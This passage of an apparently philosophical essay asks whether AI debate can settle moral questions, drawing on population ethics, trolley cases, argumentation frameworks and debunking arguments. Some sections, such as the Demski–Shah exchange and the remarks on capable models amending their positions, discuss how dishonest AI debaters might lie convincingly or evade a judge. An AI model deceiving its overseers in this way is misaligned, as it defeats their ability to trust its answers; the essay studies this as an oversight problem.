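In the prime debate, Bob had no winning attack if Alice gave the correct count. But if Arrhenius is right that the five conditions express our considered beliefs, anyone who reports those beliefs faithfully will contradict themselves, so Bob can beat a sincere debater as easily as a liar. A debater who knew the moral truth would have a consistent position, because truths can't contradict one another. But that position would violate at least one of the conditions, so the debater would have to defend something the judge finds very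 hard to believe.

Alice could keep all her comparisons by giving up transitivity, an option that some philosophers, including Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, have taken seriously. Arrhenius replies that the theorem can be restated, without assuming transitivity, as a claim about which populations people ought to choose. In the restated version, there are situations in which every available choice is wrong. Alice might accept that too, but it would not help a judge who wants to know what to do.

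### Which claim to give up

Bob has shown that at least one of Alice's three comparisons is wrong, but not which one. Total and average utilitarians both hold consistent positions, and they reject different comparisons. Total utilitarians deny that A is better than B and accept her other two claims. Average utilitarians, who rank populations by average welfare, agree with her that A is better than B and that B is better than A+. They deny that A+ is as good as A, because adding the extra people lowers the average from 10 to 7.

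Suppose the judge takes transitivity for granted and finds Alice's three claims plausible. Before Bob speaks, the judge gives them credences, or degrees of confidence, of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and treats the claims as independent. The judge therefore puts the chance that all three are true at 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. Bob shows that it is zero. The judge then rules out that case and divides the probabilities of the remaining cases by their total, 0.496. The credence that began at 0.9 falls to (0.9 − 0.504) / 0.496, or about 0.80. The table shows the results for this judge and for another who starts with the credences reversed.

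| Claim | Judge 1 before | Judge 1 after | Judge 2 before | Judge 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ is at least as good as A | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.7 | 0.40 |
| B is better than A+ | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| A is better than B | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.80 |

Judge 1 now doubts that A is better than B, and is closer to accepting the Repugnant Conclusion. Judge 2 doubts that A+ is as good as A, and is closer to accepting that adding people with lives worth living can make things worse. Both judges heard the same argument, and neither made a mistake in responding to it.

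The calculation is easier to understand in terms of doubt. Judge 1's doubts roughly doubled, from 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 to about 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. If any one of the claims is false, they can't all be true, so the new doubt about each claim is the old doubt divided by the probability that they are not all true. This holds even if the credences are not independent, though the factor would then be different. Learning of the contradiction therefore makes the judge doubt each claim more, but can't change which one the judge trusts least.

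It also lowers the judge's confidence in claims that may be true. Judge 1's confidence that B is better than A+ falls from 0.8 to 0.6, though Bob said nothing against that claim in particular. In the prime debate, by contrast, finding the factors of 57 gave the judge no reason to doubt that 59 is prime.

Philosophers have split much as the two judges did. Parfit recoiled from the conclusion and called the problem a paradox. Michael Huemer, in *In Defence of Repugnance*, treats the same argument as a proof of the Repugnant Conclusion and considers the intuition against it one of the best candidates for revision. Rocché, in *About the Badness of Existence and the Prospect of Extinction*, notes that philosophers also disagree about what would count as a solution.

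A longer debate could try to settle the choice by working out what each option implies. The encyclopedia entry *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013) lists many. Alice could discount the welfare of future people, give weight to equality or desert, or hold that enough excellent lives are better than any number of barely good ones. These theories often avoid the Repugnant Conclusion but have counterintuitive results of their own.

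Average utilitarianism is easy to test with the same numbers. Adding 100 people at 4 to population A lowers the average to 7, while adding one person at −5, whose life is worse than no life at all, lowers it only to about 9.85. An average utilitarian must therefore prefer adding the one miserable person to adding the hundred people whose lives are worth living. Many judges will count this heavily against the theory, but an average utilitarian can accept it without contradiction, so the judge must again rely on an intuition, and an opponent may appeal to a competing one.

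### Coherent but abhorrent

A debater who accepts every consequence of a monstrous position could defend it without being inconsistent. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an "ideally coherent Caligula", a version of the Roman emperor whose only policy is to make other people suffer as much as possible. Bob can describe any case, and Caligula will give the verdict that maximises suffering. If Bob asks why Caligula's own suffering should be treated differently, Caligula can reply that it is his, which he considers a relevant difference even though Bob may not.

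Philosophers disagree about whether a coherent Caligula could exist. *Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents* (Barros, 2019) follows the dispute among constructivists, who hold that what people have reason to do depends on their own practical point of view. Christine Korsgaard thinks he could not exist, because anyone who acts for reasons must follow certain principles of rationality, including Kant's categorical imperative. If she is right, Bob has a short refutation. He can start from the fact that Caligula acts for reasons and derive a principle that forbids cruelty.

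David Enoch objects that Caligula could accept arguments like Korsgaard's and not care. Perhaps he must follow the principles to count as an agent, but he might be happy to be a "shmagent", who behaves almost exactly like an agent but lacks the aim that supposedly comes with agency. Barros also rejects Korsgaard's solution. He agrees with Sharon Street that a coherent Caligula is possible and would be justified from his own point of view. Barros thinks that if we still resist Caligula after ruling out inconsistency, we are most likely trying to change his behaviour or his values. That may be worth doing, but it would not refute his position.

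A moral realist can say that Caligula is simply mistaken. This doesn't give Bob another way to refute him, because a test for contradictions won't find a mistake that is consistent with everything else Caligula believes.

Reflective equilibrium may look like a more demanding test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes John Rawls's method as starting with considered judgements, which people make in circumstances suited to moral thinking. In the wide version, they also consider the plausible alternatives to their own principles and the philosophical arguments for each. A debate could help because each debater has a reason to present the best alternative to the other's view.

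Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argue in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010) that even this test is too permissive. They imagine someone whose considered judgements include the claim that people are morally required to kill at random now and then. This person could be calm and well informed, follow the method without a mistake, and still hold the belief at the end. Kelly and McGrath think the belief would remain unreasonable, so whether a moral belief is reasonable must depend on the judgements a person starts with as well as on the method.

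Some supporters of the method, such as Baumberger and Brun, require that enough of the final commitments have some credibility apart from how well they fit together. This seems right, but it helps a judge less than it appears to. The random killer may share most of our other beliefs, in which case enough of his commitments might be credible to meet the requirement. If we instead ask the judge whether the killer's belief about killing is credible, we are asking for an intuition.

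Tristram McPherson instead argues in *The Methodological Irrelevance of Reflective Equilibrium* (2015) that reflective equilibrium describes our moral sensibilities and does not explain how anyone could have moral knowledge. Irving and Askell could accept this, because they want a debate to find out what the judge would think after reflection. But they would then have to accept that if the judge were Caligula, the cruel answer would be the right one.

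### How much protection does incoherence give?

Caligula is a philosopher's hypothetical, and a judge is unlikely to face anyone like him. Barros thinks it virtually impossible to find a real person whose values are completely coherent. He also thinks looking for inconsistencies is one of the main things people do when they disagree about values, because they have few decisive facts to appeal to. If most bad positions are also incoherent, the refutations described above may work against most of them.

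A debater who makes up verdicts to suit each question also has to keep every new answer consistent with all the earlier ones. Five answers form 10 pairs, while twenty form 190. If, purely for illustration, each pair has an independent 1% chance of containing a contradiction, the chance of at least one contradiction is about 10% after five answers and 85% after twenty. Bob can raise this chance further by choosing cases likely to conflict, and by putting them to separate copies of Alice that can't see one another's answers.

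Searching for contradictions works well against a debater who improvises, but much less well against one who derives every answer from a simple rule. Caligula needs to remember only one aim, and separate copies of him would all give the same verdicts. Someone who cares about promises, fairness and suffering has several principles to reconcile, and will probably contradict themselves more often. The method therefore favours simple moral theories over complicated ones, and there is no obvious reason to expect simple theories to be kinder or closer to the truth.

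The protection may also weaken as debaters improve. A more capable model could check its position against thousands of cases before the debate and amend it wherever it found a conflict. An honest debater could do the same to avoid losing through carelessness, but Bob would no longer have an easy way to tell the two apart. The judge would have to choose between two coherent positions. An ordinary judge would still reject Caligula's position immediately because making people suffer seems wrong, even though no one had found a contradiction in it.

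## What happens when each side can always answer with another intuition?

Caligula had nothing to counter the judge's intuition about suffering, but in many moral debates both sides have intuitions to offer. Bob appeals to an intuition about one case, Alice answers with an intuition about another, and Bob looks for a third. Philosophers have argued this way about the trolley problem for decades.

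### From the trolley to the loop

Suppose the question is whether a bystander should divert a trolley from five people onto a side track, where it will kill one. Bob says no. Alice says yes, arguing that killing one person is right when nothing else will save five.

Bob brings back the surgeon who could kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. Alice's reason implies that the surgeon should do it, which Bob says would be wrong. He has rebutted her reason by giving the judge grounds to think it false, but he has only undercut her case for diverting the trolley, because diverting it might still be right for some other reason.

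Alice could accept the unwelcome result and tell the surgeon to go ahead, but most judges would then side with Bob. Instead, she draws a distinction. The surgeon needs the healthy patient's body, whereas the bystander's plan would work even if the man on the side track weren't there. Alice now says that killing one to save five is wrong if the plan uses the one as a means. This undercuts Bob's objection, because she can agree with him about the surgeon and deny that the case shows anything about the trolley. A strict judge might complain that she has changed her original reason, which had no such exception.

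Bob then responds with a case that the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson published in 1985. The side track now loops back to the main line, so the trolley would reach the five from the other side if the man's body didn't stop it. Saving the five therefore requires hitting him, and Alice's distinction implies that diverting the trolley is now wrong. Thomson found it hard to believe that the extra track could matter so much. If the judge agrees with her, Bob has rebutted the distinction.

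Alice could again accept the result and say that diverting the trolley is wrong when the track loops. This would hurt her case less than accepting the surgeon's killing, because fewer people have firm views about loops. Or she could draw a second distinction. The bystander only moves a danger that was going to kill somebody anyway, while the surgeon creates a new danger for someone who was safe. The loop case would then no longer give the judge a reason to treat the bystander like the surgeon.

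So Bob needs a case in which moving a danger seems wrong. In one such case, flood water is heading for a house with five people in it, and a neighbour could divert the water towards a man who spent his savings to build his house where floods don't reach. If diverting the water seems wrong, Bob has rebutted the second distinction. Alice can answer that the man paid for his safety, which gives him a claim that the man on the track lacks. Bob can then look for a case about paying for safety.

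The judge has learned from this exchange that counting lives is not a complete answer, but still doesn't know whether to divert the trolley. When Alice lied about the primes, each round halved the range in which she could hide the error. Here the dispute has not become smaller, because the flood case raises as many questions as the surgeon case did. The judge needs a new intuition about a case to assess each rebuttal, and an intuition about which differences matter to assess each distinction. Alice can end a line of argument by accepting the unwelcome result, but then the judge has to decide how bad that result is.

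### One side's proof is the other's reductio

Alice's distinctions all rejected the conditional that if it is right to divert the trolley, it is right for the surgeon to kill. Suppose two other debaters both accept it. One says that diverting the trolley is right, so it is right for the surgeon to kill. The other says that it is wrong for the surgeon to kill, so diverting the trolley is wrong. The first argument is a proof, and the second is a reductio ad absurdum, which refutes a claim by deriving something unacceptable from it. Both are valid, and they differ only in whether the debater takes the judgment about the trolley or the one about the surgeon as given.

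Lugg (1986) points out in *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic* that logic does not settle whether to accept a conclusion or reject a premise. The judge will keep whichever claim they trust more, as with the three claims about populations. Even experts can reverse their views. Thomson defended diverting the trolley for many years and later concluded that a bystander must not do it.

Most judges trust their intuition about the surgeon case more than their intuition about the other case, so the reductio wins. When a judge trusts both about equally, the debate reaches a standoff, in which each side has an intuition against the other and no shared premise decides between them. Neither side then has a refutation advantage, because the intuition that supports one answer is also the objection to the other.

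### Two arguments that attack each other

In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, Dung (1995) worked out which arguments a reasonable person can accept together, given only a record of which ones attack which. His argumentation framework is a pair (*AR*, *attacks*), where *AR* is a set of arguments and *attacks* lists the pairs in which the first argument attacks the second. Dung ignores what the arguments are about.

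| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Conflict-free set | No argument in the set attacks another argument in it. |
| Acceptable argument, relative to a set | For every argument that attacks it, the set contains an argument that attacks the attacker. |
| Admissible set | The set is conflict-free, and every argument in it is acceptable relative to the set. |
| Preferred extension | An admissible set that is not part of any larger admissible set. |
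| Grounded extension | In a finite framework, the set we get by starting with the arguments that nothing attacks and repeatedly adding whatever the set now defends. |

Dung opens with a man and a woman whose countries are at war, arguing about who is blocking negotiations. He says that her government does not recognise his. She replies that his government doesn't recognise hers either. He adds that hers is a terrorist government, which would excuse his. Nothing attacks this last argument, so it enters the grounded extension. It attacks the second argument and so defends the first, which enters too. Dung uses the example to illustrate an old saying about whoever has the last word.

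A standoff needs only two arguments that attack each other, here the proof *P* and the reductio *R*. The set {*P*, *R*} is not conflict-free, but {*P*} and {*R*} are each admissible, because each argument attacks its only attacker. So there are two preferred extensions, {*P*} and {*R*}. The grounded extension is empty because both arguments are attacked. A cautious judge, who accepts only the grounded extension, accepts nothing. A bolder judge may adopt either preferred extension, but Atkinson and Bench-Capon note in *Value-based Argumentation* that the theory gives no reason to choose one over the other.

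Further argument can break the standoff if it goes unanswered. Suppose the debater defending *P* adds *T*, an objection to *R*. The grounded extension is now {*P*, *T*}, and both judges accept *P*. But if the opponent replies with *U*, and *T* and *U* attack each other, the grounded extension is empty again and the cautious judge is back where they started. The bolder judge now has three preferred extensions to choose from instead of two: {*P*, *T*}, {*P*, *U*} and {*R*, *U*}.

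Bench-Capon proves in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003) that these multiple positions come from loops. If a finite framework has more than one preferred extension and no argument attacks itself, it must contain a loop with an even number of arguments. Without loops, the judge can accept every unattacked argument, reject whatever those arguments attack, and repeat until no arguments are left. The prime debate has no loops, so the judge can start by accepting 57 = 3 × 19, which nothing attacks.

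A judge cannot break the tie between *P* and *R* by counting attacks and counter-attacks, because the two arguments have identical places in the framework. Grossi and Modgil's theory of degrees of justification uses such counts and can decide between some rival preferred extensions, but it depends only on the framework's structure, so it cannot separate *P* from *R*.

### Letting the judge's values decide

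Bench-Capon proposes adding the judge's values. Two people may disagree about raising taxes because one cares more about equality and the other about enterprise. Each can accept that the other's argument is sound and still not give way. He therefore distinguishes attacking an argument from defeating it.

In his value-based framework, every argument promotes or protects some value, and each audience has its own ranking of values. An argument defeats another that it attacks, for a given audience, unless that audience ranks the attacked argument's value higher. Suppose *P* promotes saving lives and *R* protects people from being killed for others' benefit.

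| The judge's ranking | Attacks that succeed | What the judge can accept |
|---|---|---|
| Saving lives comes first | *P* defeats *R* | *P* |
| Protection from being killed comes first | *R* defeats *P* | *R* |
| No ranking | Each defeats the other | Nothing if cautious, either if bold |

The last row also applies when both arguments serve the same value. Bench-Capon thinks a loop within a single value is a sure sign of flawed reasoning, and that people should resolve such dilemmas before they argue about what to do. That seems too quick, because someone who must choose between two people's lives may have reasoned without error.

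His most encouraging result is that some arguments, which he calls objectively acceptable, succeed under every ranking. In his example, from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman, a diabetic called Hal loses his insulin, enters the house of another diabetic, Carla, while she is out, and uses some of hers to save his life. Hal's defender says he was justified because his life was at stake. An opponent objects that he infringed Carla's property rights. The defender answers that he did not if he compensates her. Someone else objects that Hal should not have to pay, because people too poor to pay should not have to die.

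A judge who ranks life above property accepts that Hal was justified, because the objection about property cannot defeat an argument about life. A judge with the opposite ranking also accepts this, because the point about poverty fails, so the argument for compensation stands and defeats the objection about property. The two judges disagree only about whether Hal owes Carla anything, so a debater could defend Hal successfully without knowing which value the judge ranks first.

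A determined opponent can often take this security away. Bench-Capon's earlier paper, *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, suggests that debaters who dislike a result can attack an argument with another that serves the same value. Hal's opponent can say that he endangered Carla's life by using her insulin. Ranking life above property then no longer protects Hal, though a fact might, for example if he had checked that she had plenty. Opponents can also keep introducing new values. Bench-Capon observes that an argument under attack can be objectively acceptable only if there are fewer values than arguments. If every argument serves a different value, some possible judge will always rank the attacker's value highest.

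Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, found that the judge's values matter in the same way when language models argue. In their system, a separate adjudicator scores the models' arguments on logic and ethics, and the user chooses the adjudicator's ethical outlook from a list of six. The adjudicator's value system determined the overall course of the debates. Users can give ethics no weight in the scoring, but Giovannelli and Kent acknowledge that the model still has values from its training.

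A ranking therefore gives the judge a reason to pick *P* or *R*, but the reason comes from the judge. That is fine if the aim is to find out what this judge would think on reflection, provided that the ranking would survive reflection too. But if the aim is to find out whether the surgeon should kill, the judge has instead answered a question about their own priorities, which the debaters may never have discussed.

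### The last word

A debate has to stop at some point, so it needs a rule for turning an unfinished exchange into a verdict. One simple rule gives the win to whoever made the last unanswered point. If each side can always reply, the winner is whoever speaks last. In Dung's terms, suppose each statement attacks only the one before it. After five statements, the grounded extension contains the first, third and fifth. After a sixth, it contains the second, fourth and sixth instead.

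Another rule adds up the strengths of each side's intuitions. Suppose Alice's first intuition has a strength of 1, Bob's first has a strength of 0.8, and each later intuition is half as strong as that side's previous one. As the debate continues, Alice's total approaches 2 and Bob's approaches 1.6. The table shows what happens if Bob speaks first.

| Statement | Alice's total | Bob's total | Winner by last word | Winner by total |
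|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's first | 0 | 0.8 | Bob | Bob |
| Alice's first | 1 | 0.8 | Alice | Alice |
| Bob's second | 1 | 1.2 | Bob | Bob |
| Alice's second | 1.5 | 1.2 | Alice | Alice |
| Bob's third | 1.5 | 1.4 | Bob | Alice |
| Alice's third | 1.75 | 1.4 | Alice | Alice |
| Bob's fourth | 1.75 | 1.5 | Bob | Alice |

The lead changes after every statement under the last-word rule, but it stops changing after the fourth statement under the adding rule. After that, it doesn't matter who speaks last, so the adding rule can give the judge a stable answer even if the debaters could go on forever.

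The arithmetic assumes that the judge can measure both sides' intuitions on a common scale. But nothing in the debate determines how to weigh the wrongness of using a man's body against the goodness of saving four extra lives. If the judge overrated all of Bob's intuitions by 30%, Bob's total would approach 2.08 and he would win.

Adding up intuitions also assumes that they are not repeats of one another. The killings in the surgeon and footbridge cases may both seem wrong because of a single feeling about using people, and a judge who adds the two together counts that feeling twice. A debater who is short of material has an incentive to present an old intuition as a new case. Noticing this may take considerable skill, since trolley debates are about whether two cases are morally the same.

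The strengths must also shrink fast enough. Debaters will probably use their best points first, so each point should be no stronger than the last, but that isn't enough. If Bob had an unlimited supply of independent points worth 0.1 each, his twenty-first would take him past Alice's limit of 2. Giovannelli and Kent's agents try to maximise a score that has a ceiling but still rewards having more claims. The score is the average strength of a position's *n* claims multiplied by *n*/(*n* + 1), so nine claims of strength 0.6 score higher (0.54) than one claim of strength 0.9 (0.45).

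Irving and colleagues propose testing for convergence by asking for the judge's view after each statement. This would detect a judge who follows the last word, but not one who settled on Alice after counting the same intuition three times. To make the speaking order fairer, they suggest having the debaters make their statements simultaneously, holding two debates with the order reversed, or giving one side a fixed handicap, as in Go, where the second player receives 6.5 extra points. If the last word decides everything, reversing the order gives each debater one win. This shows the judge that the first verdict depended only on speaking order, but doesn't help the judge decide whether to divert the trolley.

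### Can a dishonest debater always find a reply?

Proponents of AI debate usually hope that liars will eventually run out of convincing things to say. Abram Demski examined this hope in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, and Rohin Shah disputed his analysis in the comments. Demski assumes that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation that would show the judge what is wrong with it. But he allows that a dishonest reply to a good argument might also convince the judge.

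He proposed scoring each statement separately. A debater who seems to refute the previous statement gains 1 point, and the other debater loses 2. Either debater can concede and lose nothing more. If the penalty were only 1, a false reply would net zero points at worst, and it would gain a point whenever the debate ended before the opponent could answer. With a penalty of 2, a reply that the opponent refutes with probability *q* earns 1 − 2*q* points on average, so lying loses points on average if the opponent will expose more than half of all lies.

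The same formula also applies to honest replies. If a true objection is more likely than not to get a convincing false answer, the honest debater does better by conceding. Shah pointed out that the first speaker could then lie and expect no challenge. He argued that if every statement has a convincing reply, no scoring rule based on the judge's reactions can make honesty the only equilibrium, because nothing in the game distinguishes honest statements from dishonest ones. Demski accepted this and admitted that he had given little reason to prefer his scoring rule.

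They still disagreed about what to assume instead. Shah thought debate needs some honest arguments that have no convincing dishonest reply. Demski preferred the weaker assumption that such replies may always exist but are harder to find than honest ones. Shah's condition seems likely to hold for some moral claims, such as that enjoyment is better than suffering, but much less likely to hold for either answer to the trolley problem. Demski's assumption doesn't obviously help there, because a model trained on the philosophical literature can draw on good replies to both sides.

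Shah also argued for optimism on the grounds that if the honest answer rests on a finite tree of claims and the opponent has to dispute one of them, the debate will narrow as it did with the primes. Demski replied that the opponent might not dispute any of the claims. For example, when an honest debater breaks 2 + 2 = 4 into smaller sums, the opponent can say that 2 + 2 must be 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and 2 + 2 is one less. If asked to defend 2 + 3 = 6, the opponent can appeal to 2 + 4 = 7, and so on forever.

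Bob did something similar with the surgeon, giving the judge a reason to reject Alice's conclusion without first saying which step of her reasoning was wrong. Shah suggested making the debaters explore both sides' arguments, which would only double the work. This should work for sums, because the honest argument soon reaches something the judge can check and the dishonest one never does. In the trolley debate, the honest argument may not reach anything the judge can check either.

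### Arguing that nobody can tell

Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who, instead of picking a side, admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. In the holiday debate, Alice could say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare with any confidence. If Bob named an advantage of Bali, Alice would try to answer with an advantage of Alaska that the judge could not compare with it. To beat her, Bob would have to name an advantage she could not answer this way.

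Sometimes "we can't tell" is plainly the right answer. Demski and Shah discussed what Plato had for lunch two days before he met Socrates. Even if he had fish, no argument could establish it. Shah said the honest answer is that we can't tell from the information we have. If the opponent disagrees, the honest debater can challenge them to do better, and the opponent will fail.

Irving and colleagues also describe a debater who claims that a game will last too long for a 100-move debate to settle. The debaters test this by playing. The claim is wrong if the opponent wins within 100 moves, and right if the debater who made it survives. A longer debate might remove this kind of ignorance, since it comes from the debate's length. But more statements may not help if the judge can't compare the two holidays.

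On this model, Alice could say that nobody can tell whether to divert the trolley, and promise to match every intuition Bob offers with an equally strong opposing one. If she can, she deserves to win, and the judge has learned something true about the state of the argument. But if debaters can always find another intuition, the same argument will succeed on every moral question. Irving and colleagues warn that debate is useless if the best strategy is to argue that we can never know anything for certain.

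The plea that nobody can tell is most useful to a debater whose answer is bad. Someone defending slavery before a modern judge has almost no chance of winning outright, but might persuade the judge that the matter is complicated. Honest debaters may be tempted too. If Alice has a 60% chance of winning with the answer she believes and an 80% chance with the plea, she will make the plea, and the judge will never hear her answer.

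Designers could make a successful plea of ignorance score less than a win. If it scored 0.7 of a win, Alice would expect 0.56 from pleading ignorance and would give her real answer instead. But the right reduction depends on how readily judges accept the plea, and Irving and colleagues say that designers can measure the problem only in part. Designers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance so often that debate became useless, but they might miss an unjustified plea if the opponent couldn't show that it was unjustified.

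### When the debaters share too little

Some philosophers think that argument can't settle certain disagreements. Fogelin, in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985, reprinted 2005), says that people must already agree on a lot before they can argue. Two people who disagree about how many triples a baseball player hit can look it up, because they both trust the record book. In a deep disagreement, the parties' basic principles clash and they share no procedure for settling which is right, though both may be unbiased, consistent and rigorous. Fogelin concludes that no rational procedure can resolve such a disagreement, and even that the conditions for arguing no longer exist.

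One of his examples is abortion. The two sides can agree about when a heartbeat begins and when a fetus could survive outside the womb, and both can believe human life is sacred, but they still disagree about the moral status of the fetus. Another example is racial quotas. Opponents say quotas help some individuals who never suffered from prejudice and burden others who never gained from it. Supporters can grant all of this and reply that the prejudice was against a group.

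Lugg thinks Fogelin has misdescribed his own examples. People on both sides of these debates do argue, often very well, because they share a great deal. They just don't yet agree on enough to settle the matter. Lugg thinks argument can produce shared ground. As people discover weaknesses in their own views and strengths in their opponents', their positions may gradually converge. In 1986 he saw no satisfactory way to resolve the dispute about quotas, but he thought one might emerge, and that the two sides could meanwhile negotiate a position they could live with.

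Lugg's account fits the trolley debate better than Fogelin's. Alice and Bob agree that the surgeon must not kill, that five deaths are worse than one, and that a relevant difference between cases would justify different verdicts. They disagree about which differences are relevant, and each new case gives them more to reason from. But convergence is only weak evidence that they have found the right answer, since people can also converge on a shared prejudice.

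*Resolution of Deep Disagreement* (Henderson, 2020) distinguishes two readings of Fogelin. Epistemologists have tended to take him to mean that basic principles, by their nature, make rational argument impossible, and argumentation theorists that the parties lack common ground. A lack of common ground between the debaters matters less in AI debate than in ordinary life, because they are trying to convince the judge, not each other. Even if they shared no common ground, they could still argue usefully from premises the judge accepts.

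The trouble returns when the debaters disagree about one of the judge's own basic principles. Suppose Alice defends quotas before a judge who believes that only individuals can have claims of justice. Lugg's gradual process might eventually change this judge's mind, but Alice can make only a few short statements in a debate. She and Bob also can't negotiate a compromise, because a debater who changes answers loses.

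## Can a debater discredit an intuition by showing where it comes from?

When a debate reaches a standoff, Alice has no fact that would show Bob's intuition to be false, but she may be able to explain why the judge shares it. Suppose the judge thinks that pushing the man off the footbridge is wrong, and Alice replies that people often answer differently if they hear the trolley cases in another order. An experimenter can test her claim by reversing the order and counting the answers, even though nobody can look up whether the push is wrong. If Alice is right, she has undercut Bob's premise, and the debate has narrowed to a claim that can be checked.

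Discrediting intuitions by showing where they come from could restore part of truth's refutation advantage, but only if the intuitions behind false moral claims are easier to discredit this way than those behind true ones.

### The form of the argument

Philosophers call Alice's move a debunking argument. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives it two premises. The causal premise is that some process explains why a person believes a claim. The epistemic premise is that this process is "off track", meaning it doesn't lead people towards the truth. The conclusion is that the person isn't justified in believing the claim. For example, someone who chose a belief by tossing a coin should give it up once they remember that they chose it that way.

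The origins of a belief are often irrelevant. Kahane mentions a speculation that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease. Even if they did, a critic would still have to answer Marx's arguments. But arguments have to end somewhere, and in ethics they often end at an intuition. Someone who thinks that pain is bad in itself probably has no further argument for that view if a debunker discredits the intuition. So debunking works best against the premises that are hardest to attack in other ways.

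The causal premise requires the off-track process to explain the belief so fully that it leaves no room for a process that does track the truth. Showing that something irrelevant influenced the belief is not enough. If Einstein had been more musical, he might never have taken up physics, but that is no reason to doubt relativity. Even if Alice establishes the premise, she has shown only that the judge lacks support for believing the push is wrong. That belief could still be true, just as a coin toss can give the right answer.

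### Debunking the footbridge intuition

Most people would throw a switch to divert the trolley but would not push the man. In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*, Greene attributes the difference to emotion. He thinks the idea of hurting someone "up close and personal" sets off a kind of alarm, which evolved because our ancestors had to restrain violence within their groups. Throwing a switch doesn't set it off, so people weigh the deaths more calmly.

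Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, argues that it makes no moral difference that one way of killing was possible a million years ago and the other only became possible in the last two centuries. He concludes that the cases are morally alike and that it would be right to push.

Greene also offers a way to spot a rationalisation without examining its reasoning. A friend might praise some of her dates for their wit and dismiss others as self-absorbed. If she liked everyone taller than six foot four and nobody shorter, you would suspect that height explains her verdicts, however good her reasons sound. Greene thinks emotion similarly predicts the verdicts of philosophers who defend the footbridge intuition with theories of rights. If he is right, Alice can cast doubt on all of Bob's distinctions together, without finding a counterexample to each.

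The causal premise has had a mixed record, though. Greene's team first classed a dilemma as personal if the agent would create a new threat that seriously injures a particular person. *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* describes a counterexample from the philosopher Frances Kamm, in which five people sit on a giant turntable in a trolley's path. Turning it moves them to safety but rams it into a bystander, who dies. Kamm thinks this is permissible, even though it meets the team's criteria for a personal harm. Greene has conceded that the criteria don't work. A reanalysis of his team's data also contradicted their finding that people who approve of pushing someone in front of the trolley take longer to answer. Singer had relied on that finding as a sign that these people reason their way past an emotion.

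Later experiments point to a narrower cause. *Pushing moral buttons* (Greene, 2009) found that people judge a harm more harshly when the agent's own muscles supply the force. In the British Psychological Society's account, students thought pushing the victim with a pole was as bad as pushing him by hand, and that both were worse than dropping him through a trapdoor with a switch. The distance to the switch made no difference.

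Alice can now say that the judge's intuition responds to muscle power, which hardly anyone considers morally important. Bob can point out that force mattered only when the agent harmed the victim intentionally, and that intentions do seem important. But this doesn't fully answer her, because opening the trapdoor is intentional too.

### How far the doubt spreads

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that evolution helps explain why we value our own survival, put our children before strangers and think we should return favours. She uses this to challenge moral realism. If realists say that natural selection has nothing to do with moral truth, then our evolved values could match that truth only by luck, like a boat reaching Bermuda by drifting on the wind and tides.

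Realists could instead say that selection favoured ancestors who grasped moral truths. Street thinks a simpler explanation is better, namely that ancestors who felt they had reason to look after their children left more descendants, whether or not the feeling was correct. She also denies that reflection can correct for selection's influence, because we can test a value judgement only against other value judgements, which selection also shaped. She concludes that realism is mistaken and that what is valuable depends on our own attitudes.

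Kahane uses the same reasoning against Greene and Singer. Singer says that evolution didn't give us the belief that five deaths are worse than one, since selection favours concern for relatives and useful partners over concern for humanity at large. He thinks this belief may be a rational intuition. Kahane replies by imagining a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. A visitor tells him that his yard isn't special, so he should count all the grass in the world. But if counting grass is pointless, counting more of it is pointless too. Likewise, if evolution discredits our concern for our own families, we can't rescue that concern by extending it to strangers.

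Utilitarians also need a view about what makes a life go well, and the belief that pain is bad is among the easiest to explain by evolution. *Evolution and impartiality* (Kahane, 2014) argues that this creates a dilemma for Singer and his co-author Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek. Either their argument discredits the belief that suffering is bad along with partiality, or that belief can be defended and their argument against partiality fails.

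A selective debunker can reply that evolution explains some moral beliefs better than others. Moral beliefs vary widely between and within cultures, so evolution can't fully explain them all. Kahane accepts that we might then lower our confidence in each belief according to how strongly evolution has shaped it. But he expects this to remove so much that what survived wouldn't resemble any current moral theory, including utilitarianism.

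Another reply is that we know some moral claims, such as that it is wrong to set fire to cats for fun, with more certainty than any premise of the debunking argument. This is a good defence of the claim about cats, but it would also protect the footbridge intuition of anyone who felt equally sure about that, so it won't help Alice debunk one intuition and keep another.

Kahane also points out that these evolutionary arguments assume there are moral truths independent of our attitudes. If the right answer is whatever the judge would think after full reflection, as Irving and Askell propose, there is no independent truth for evolution to have led the judge away from. Alice's story about primates then matters only if knowing it would change the judge's mind. An order effect is harder to dismiss, because a judge whose answer to the same question changes with the order of presentation is inconsistent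 by their own standards.

### Order and wording effects in people

People are more likely to treat pushing the man and throwing the switch as morally equivalent if they read about the push first, according to Schwitzgebel (2014). *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found order effects about as large in professional philosophers as in two comparison groups, even though philosophers have usually known the cases for years. The cases included pairs such as snatching a drowning person's life vest and failing to offer one, or a drunk driver who hits a tree and one who hits a girl. The order also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

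*The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios* (Schwitzgebel 2011) reports that, on one set of cases, 54% of philosophers gave a certain pattern of answers when they saw the cases in one order, and 73% did when they saw them in the other. Among those with a PhD in ethics, the figures were 50% and 75%.

In a second study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) made some participants pause and encouraged them to consider other versions of the scenario or other ways of describing it. This didn't reduce the effects. The effects also weren't smaller among people who knew the trolley problem, said they already had a stable opinion or claimed expertise on the issue. Later work has confirmed that order affects philosophers' judgments, according to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021).

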